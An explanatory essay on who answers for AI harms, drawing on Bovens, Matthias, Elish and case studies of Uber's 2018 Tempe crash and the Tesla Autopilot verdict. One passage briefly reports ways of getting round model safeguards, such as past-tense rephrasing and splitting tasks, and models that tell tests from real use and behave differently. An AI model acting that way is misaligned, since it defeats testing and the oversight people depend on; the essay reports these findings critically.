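# Who answers for the testing and results of AI systems used at scale

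## What accountability means, and why technical safeguards do not settle it

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) is about who has to answer when an AI system harms someone. This covers who explains how the developer tested the system and why it went into use, and who puts things right. The subject predates AI, and lawyers and scholars of public administration worked out most of its vocabulary for government departments, hospitals and dangerous machinery. AI adds two difficulties. Developers cannot fully predict how their systems will behave, and a single system may serve so many people that a very rare fault happens every day.

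### Accountability and its neighbours

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the usage in political speech, where the word often means little more than good conduct. Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under his definition, the actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, so a minister who stays in office after a hostile inquiry has still answered to it.

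A developer that posts its test results on a website is being transparent, but it is not yet accountable, because nobody in particular can make it defend those results. A forum will probably need the results to hold the developer to account.

The distinction between accountability and control matters more for AI. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, the one that works by making people explain themselves. Other forms, such as orders, incentives and laws, steer conduct, often in advance. Technical controls, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a monitor, an isolated test environment or an automatic stop, also steer conduct in advance. They may well prevent harm, but if they fail, anyone injured still needs someone to question.

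Responsibility is a looser word. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, separates its senses with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she drops the tube, she has caused the deaths that follow but is not to blame for them. If she drops it on purpose, she is morally responsible. Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

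Liability is a legal obligation to pay or undergo a penalty, and a company can easily meet it without being accountable. A company that settles a claim out of court, for example, may pay in full and explain nothing. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the parties argue in court about what a careful company would have done. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the harm and its cause (and, under many product laws, a defect), but doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the defendant's diligence is no defence. Which kind of liability applies to an AI system depends on the jurisdiction and the statute.

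Several parties might have to answer for one system, such as a model that reads chest X-rays. The developer built and trained the model. The hospital that uses it is the deployer, and the radiologist who looks at its output is the operator. An independent evaluator may have tested the model or checked the developer's tests. A regulator, a public body with legal powers, sets conditions on the model's sale or use and can punish breaches. The radiologist's role is called human oversight, which means that a person watches the system and is supposed to correct or stop it.

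The parties can be held accountable in different ways. A court can order the developer or the hospital to compensate a patient. A regulator can fine either of them, and a prosecutor can seek a criminal conviction. The hospital can dismiss the radiologist, and a minister may have to resign if the hospital is public. Of these, only compensation directly helps the patient.

### Many hands

With so many parties involved, it is hard to find the right one to question, even when everybody is honest. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase Bovens takes from a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. An organisation's final actions are the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because committees draft, departments amend, and people leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly.

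In a famous software failure well before modern AI, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch on 4 June 1996, with direct losses of about $370 million. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll 2020) traces the failure to a routine that crashed 37 seconds into the flight when it tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format. The rocket carried a backup copy of the software, but it was running the same calculation and crashed too. The guidance system then treated the resulting bad data as a deviation from course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The routine that crashed had no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board spread responsibility across programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers. Many of them could have exposed the fault, and no individual took the blame.

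According to Bovens, a forum can deal with this in several ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, and leave it to deal with its own people. It can make the chief answer for everybody. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust. Or it can judge each person by what they did, which is fairest but needs the most information.

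AI makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the people involved work for different organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes responsibility as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The review leaves open whether existing liability law is adequate.

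### The responsibility gap and its critics

In a case of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome, somebody is responsible, but it is hard to work out who and to what extent. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for what some machines do.

Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could control. With an ordinary product, control passes from the manufacturer to the user along with the operating manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting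 costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm these machines cause.

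The premise about prediction still holds, as Bengio and colleagues report that developers still cannot always foresee what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model. The conclusion is weaker. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) distinguishes the decision to put an uncontrollable machine into use from the decision to accept that nobody answers for it. A society can make the first without the second. Strict liability already works this way, since it holds people liable for outcomes they could not control. Johnson argues that people negotiate who will answer for a technology while they develop, test and use it. If a gap in responsibility does open, it will result from human choices about who owes what to whom, not from the machine's complexity.

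*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion through the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The same reasoning applies to anyone who uses an AI system knowing what kinds of accident it can have. The chapter concedes that a real gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. For a system with millions of users, that exception is probably narrow, because a harm that surprises everyone in the first week is foreseeable by the second month, once users have complained.

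One of Matthias's own examples also fits poorly with the conclusion. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its programmer has tilted it towards false alarms because a missed tumour is worse. Matthias excuses the programmer on the grounds that nobody could have done better. Blame may be unfair here, but the programmer can still have a duty to explain, because the tilt was a decision that the programmer could explain to a patient who went through a needless cancer scare.

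None of these replies settles which human should answer. The handbook chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit, for example the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reasons to distrust that instinct. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

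Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic system had started. But a relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had tolerated trouble in the pipe at fault for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

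Operators of AI systems are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, when their own judgment would have done better. Bengio and colleagues list this among the limits of human oversight, and add that some systems act too fast, or for too many users, for a person to check. An organisation can therefore put someone formally in charge who could not fairly be held accountable for the result.

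### What technical safeguards leave open

Better engineering can partly make up for unreliable human supervisors. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, and report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to. But they found that, as of February 2026, safeguards did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. Researchers got past some models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Users could also evade safeguards by splitting a forbidden task into steps that looked harmless. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other outsiders. Developers respond by stacking several safeguards, so that one catches what another lets through. This helps to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons, unlike the two copies of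 Ariane's software, which failed for the same reason.

Every safeguard also reflects somebody's decisions about what to look for and how much failure to tolerate. Engineers usually check a system against rules they wrote beforehand. Kroll distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones, and notes that many organisations have suffered data breaches while holding certificates of good practice. Bengio and colleagues found that companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through their own policies, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision before release. Most of the safety frameworks that AI developers have published lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

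Much depends on that tolerance when a system is used at scale. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a chatbot and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (For any large number *n* of clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) If people then use the chatbot 100 million times a day, a failure rate at the bound means 30,000 failures daily.

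The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would then fail about 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three full days of real traffic.

The problem is worse when tests don't resemble real use, which is often the case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can now also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

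Whether 30,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on what the failures are, and the calculation counts a clumsy sentence the same as a wrong dose of medicine. Someone at the developer has to decide which failures are tolerable, and a forum can ask that person to explain the decision. Filters and monitors also don't settle who pays to treat a patient who took the wrong dose. A company, an insurer or the public has to pay, and they can do so without a finding of blame. Matthias observes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

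*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a version of a serious argument that the search for someone to answer is a distraction, and that engineers prevent more harm than judges do. If the aim is to stop a harm from recurring, punishment is only one means. When a hiring algorithm ignores every woman's cover letter, a programmer who repairs it prevents the next injustice, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the last one. The Ariane 5 failure fits this view, since Kroll reports that it significantly changed engineering practice although no individual answered for it. Similarly, a filter that caught 99 of every 100 failures would cut the upper bound on the chatbot's failures from 30,000 a day to 300, and a lawsuit probably could not do as much as quickly.

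This seems largely right about how to prevent harm, but it does not explain why anyone would pay the programmer to make the repair. The Ariane failure set back the European Space Agency's launch programme by several years, so the agency had good reason to learn from it. AI frequently harms people outside the company that built the system. Bengio and colleagues note that companies then have less reason to invest in preventing the harm, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Johnson wants to keep humans answerable for a similar reason, to maintain pressure on developers to make their systems safe. If that is correct, developers build the filter partly because they may have to answer for harm.

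In a particular crash, scandal or lawsuit, five questions need answers. Who tested the system, and did the tests resemble its real use? Who knew about the fault, and when? Who decided to release the system or keep it running? Who paid, and did the money reach the people it harmed? Did the technical controls work, did they fail, or had somebody switched them off?

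## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: the operator was convicted, the company was not charged

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had built the software and was running the tests, so it was both developer and deployer. The operator was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee who sat alone behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed.

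The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The record of the last few seconds is so detailed because Uber handed over the car's data and video.

### What the software did

The car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

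| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
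| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. For about four seconds, it therefore tracked her as a series of new objects, none of them crossing the road.

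In the last 1.2 seconds, the software followed a separate set of rules. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking too abruptly. It then held off braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. If the danger remained, the software braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

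Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At 43 mph it would then need about 21 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration), and it was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even if the car had braked at once, it might still have hit Herzberg, but far more slowly.

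### What Uber had decided beforehand

The software behaved as Uber's engineers had designed it to. Matthias's responsibility gap requires a machine that learns to act in ways nobody could foresee, which did not happen here. People at Uber had made a series of choices, most of which look worse together than individually.

The engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement, but it would not have treated crossing the road as her likely goal. Yet Uber's trainers were preparing operators for such pedestrians with motorised dummies on a closed track, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber's cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company had good reason to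 expect someone to cross there.

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber had these switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supported it. In those tests, a standard car of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. By December 2018 Uber had resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency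 and agreeing with Volvo which system should have priority.

Uber was relying on the operator because it had switched off the car's factory emergency braking and limited its own software's braking in emergencies. It had also recently made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, with a tablet to simplify the recording. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. Lauren Smiley's *'I'm the Operator'* (Wired, 2022) reports that employees remembered managers telling operators to "crush miles", and that some staff heard the aim was to get more out of the money spent on labour. Uber denied that cost was a factor.

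Supervision of the operators was weak too. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez. Uber's self-driving division, with more than 1,000 employees, had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

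Wired reports that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a safety warning to executives and lawyers. Miller complained that operators were damaging cars nearly every other day, asked for a second person in each car, and wrote that a much smaller fleet would make an accident significantly less likely. The email shows that senior people had been warned about staffing, but not that anybody at Uber knew of the particular flaw that killed Herzberg.

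### How much was Vasquez's fault?

Vasquez had a rule to follow, a clear view and a working brake pedal. The NTSB found that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

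The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Tempe police called the collision "entirely avoidable".

What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. In April 2018 she told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet, but its log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2023). Their account would shift some of the blame to Uber, because the company's own program would have distracted her, although she would still have been looking away from the road.

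The argument for blaming Uber instead starts from research on supervision. People who watch a machine that nearly always works gradually stop watching it properly. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and it is closely related to the automation bias described earlier. The effect is stronger when failures are rarer, so people supervise a system less well as it improves. The NTSB said of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

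Other people supervising self-driving cars were also distracted. Wired reported that Google ended a trial in 2013 within weeks, after employees supervising its cars typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. One Uber operator in Pittsburgh reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light on his first day alone. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. Another Uber operator, Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster at the company's Tempe base warning against phone use, lost his job for taking a picture of a vapour trail. Both men told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car.

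The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Marc Green calls this ranking inexplicable. He argues that if a loss of vigilance is inevitable after dozens of uneventful laps, it makes no sense to name the operator as the cause and the company that arranged the laps as a contributor.

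Green has a point about the ranking, but complacency better explains why an operator's eyes might wander than why the operator would stream a television programme. The stream began at 9:16 pm, before the car had reached a public road. Beltran, who might have been expected to sympathise, told Wired that this was "going above and beyond not doing your job".

This makes Tempe an imperfect example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island were working from a wrong reading, whereas Vasquez could have prevented the collision by looking up a few seconds earlier, and she knew that watching the road was her job. It is fair to hold her responsible for that, but she could not control whether the factory brakes worked, whether the software warned her in time, or whether anyone sat beside her. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones and should have expected another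 to do the same. Vasquez's blame does not reduce Uber's, and the case fits Elish's concept mainly because she was convicted while the company was not charged.

### Who had to answer

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. The daughter, who had been homeless, told Wired that the sum was in the low millions, and she and Herzberg's husband used it to buy a house. Months later Uber also settled with Herzberg's parents and son. The law professor Ryan Calo pointed out to Marshall, another Wired journalist, that Uber faced only the victim and her family in the civil claim but would have faced the public in a criminal case.

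Prosecutors never brought that criminal case against Uber. Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed the file to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had earlier worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not depict events accurately.

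Once Uber was cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, and the case returned there with only Vasquez left to consider. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision and argued that Uber should share the blame, since a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments or decided which phone she had been looking at.

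Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. Two months later it closed its Tempe operation and laid off nearly 300 people there, most of whom had nothing to do with the crash. No executive is known to have lost a job over it, and some employees told Wired that this surprised them. In April 2019, a month after Polk's letter, outside investors put $1 billion into the self-driving division.

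Uber explained itself to what Bovens calls a forum when it answered the NTSB's questions at length. But the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A criminal court could have imposed a penalty, but the prosecutor chose not to charge Uber and gave no reasons. The family received money in a settlement with undisclosed terms. No single body questioned Uber, judged it and had the power to punish it, whereas Vasquez faced a criminal court that could do all three.

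### Rules for testing on public roads

Nobody outside Uber had checked its safety arrangements before the cars went on the road. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars after the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them on Twitter within hours. Arizona asked for no application or safety plan if a company kept a person in the car, and it had no requirements for how that person should work.

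The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit a self-assessment. By November 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA did not evaluate the submissions.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator's attention. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt (2019) conceded that a standard "vision test" for automated cars would be hard to devise. He argued that without one, a regulator has to assess a developer's safeguards as a whole.

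NHTSA (2020) declined the following March. It replied that developers had reached no consensus on how to evaluate such information, that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to transparency and safety, and that it would reconsider the recommendations once understanding had improved. The lack of consensus is a reasonable objection to grading a car's perception, but a weaker one to the NTSB's proposal, because the worst gaps in Uber's preparations would have been visible on paper. Even without an agreed measure of machine vision, a regulator could have seen that Uber had no safety plan, put only one person in each car and hardly checked on that person.

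Pennsylvania's experience supports the NTSB here. After the crash, the state introduced a review in which developers explain how they will deal with inattentive operators. Tests above 25 mph require either a second person or enhanced training. Although the review was voluntary, all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and the state asked each of them for more documents or clarification before granting a permit. When Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A camera in the car sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

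Arizona had changed nothing by the time the NTSB published its report, so another developer could still test there as Uber had. Twenty-one states had no rules on testing self-driving cars. Nobody had studied whether the stricter states' rules reduced crashes, so the NTSB avoided presenting them as proven models. California's requirement that companies report how often the software hands over control may encourage them to keep the software driving when it should stop.

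In June 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including those in test vehicles. It loosened the requirement in 2025 but kept it in place. These reports help a regulator find out what went wrong after a crash. The NTSB had asked for earlier oversight, in which developers would have to submit a safety plan to the regulator for evaluation.

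## Tesla's Autopilot verdict: dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

A criminal court tries only those a prosecutor charges, which in Tempe meant the operator alone, but a civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*, finding the driver of a Tesla 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

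Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla developed the system. George McGee owned the car, chose when to switch Autopilot on and was supposed to supervise it, so he was both deployer and operator. Unlike Uber's operators, he had no employer to train or monitor him.

### The crash in Key Largo

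On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S from his office in Boca Raton to his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was on a call with an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

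In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Beth Bloom, the federal judge in Miami who heard the case, set out the undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit and left Autopilot steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet (46 metres) away, and showed only a visual alert.

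McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He told police he had looked down and run the stop sign.

### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla, and Bloom dismissed two of them before trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning an error in making a particular car, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The other alleged negligent misrepresentation, and it failed because Benavides and Angulo had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

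The claims for defective design and failure to warn went to the jury. Both were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove a defect but not carelessness. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. Under either test, jurors must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019.

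The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did too little to keep them attentive, and had not designed the car to brake for the obstacles it detected.

#### Where drivers could switch it on

Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on almost anywhere, including the two-lane county road where McGee crashed. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not reply.

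Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that it was normal for the industry not to restrict driver assistance to particular roads. More than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT6 had such a restriction. Its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, while Tesla's did not. Tesla also said that a map-based restriction would have been of little use because its system followed lane markings through cameras and was not built around maps.

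Industry practice is good evidence of what consumers expected, but the technical objection is less convincing. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit when the car was off the highway, so Tesla evidently had some way to tell highways from other roads. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, also concluded that Tesla had the technology to block Autopilot on that road.

#### Keeping the driver's attention

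Tesla monitored drivers' attention by checking for the force of their hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On his last drive, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

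Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought a later version of the system would probably have suspended him before the crash. She conceded she could not know whether he would have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

Tesla replied that only four cars in 2019 used a camera to monitor the driver, and that McGee had kept his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. The monitoring system therefore worked as designed, but it could not detect that he was looking at the floor while holding the wheel. The strikeouts seem to be the best evidence against Tesla. Uber's managers could have learned that Vasquez was looking away by watching her video, whereas Tesla's system had already identified McGee as inattentive 23 times, and a longer lockout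 would have needed no new sensor.

#### Braking

The third theory was weaker. Tesla said that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car on the market could have stopped for a Tahoe parked side-on beyond a junction while the driver pressed the accelerator. The car had detected the obstacles in "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and was not connected to the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have produced false alarms, and unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes, and Moore never firmly concluded that they should have operated.

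#### Warnings

The manual contained pages of warnings about death and injury, which McGee had not read. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim for failure to warn. Bloom let this claim proceed because Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings had testified that the warnings were hard to find there. When drivers switched Autopilot on, they saw messages with instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, but no mention of the danger of disobeying. Bloom considered these messages instructions, not warnings.

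### Marketing as a ground of liability

Although the misrepresentation claim had failed, Tesla's marketing mattered to the claim for failure to warn. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom instead asked whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous. Tesla's publicity gave ordinary drivers reasons to think it was safe.

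Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla staged parts of the film, and one car crashed during filming. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash that led to the verdict, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

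There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think they had influenced his decision to buy the car. This made no difference to the obviousness question, which legally depends on what a reasonable consumer would believe. McGee's own beliefs mattered for the duty to warn, because Tesla did not have to warn him of a danger he already understood. He knew he was responsible for driving, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

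The number of drivers who misunderstood the system is uncertain. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. NHTSA later concluded that the name was misleading and noted that rivals generally used more cautious words, such as "assist". Tesla objected that Musk's statements were about future cars, which is true of his prediction just before the crash but not of his claim that Autopilot was already safer than a person.

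Customers who bought a car because of such claims have a more direct case, though they too may struggle to prove they relied on them. Buyers have brought a class action over Tesla's promises about its cars' "self-driving" capabilities. Tesla argues that nothing shows every class member saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

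### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", and that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few people. The plaintiffs' side conceded that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision.

Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, provided each was substantial. McGee's admission that he should have been watching did not rule out that Autopilot's design had encouraged him to stop watching. The jury evidently agreed, but assigned him twice as much fault as Tesla. That split seems defensible, because McGee made the final error and could have prevented the crash by looking up, while Tesla could have locked him out of the system weeks earlier.

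### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury first valued the plaintiffs' losses without regard to who was at fault. It awarded Benavides's parents a combined $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and it put Angulo's losses at $70 million, although the plaintiffs had asked for only $54 million for him. The total was $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of this, because Florida generally does not make one wrongdoer pay for another's portion:

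- Benavides's estate: 33% of $59 million = $19.47 million
- Angulo: 33% of $70 million = $23.1 million
- Tesla's total: 33% of $129 million = $42.57 million

The other 67%, or $86.43 million, is McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial, so they cannot collect his share from Tesla. Few individuals could pay that much, so the plaintiffs may have received much less than the jury thought they had lost.

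The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which make up 82% of the $242.57 million Tesla owes. Fault shares do not reduce punitive damages, because these damages are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

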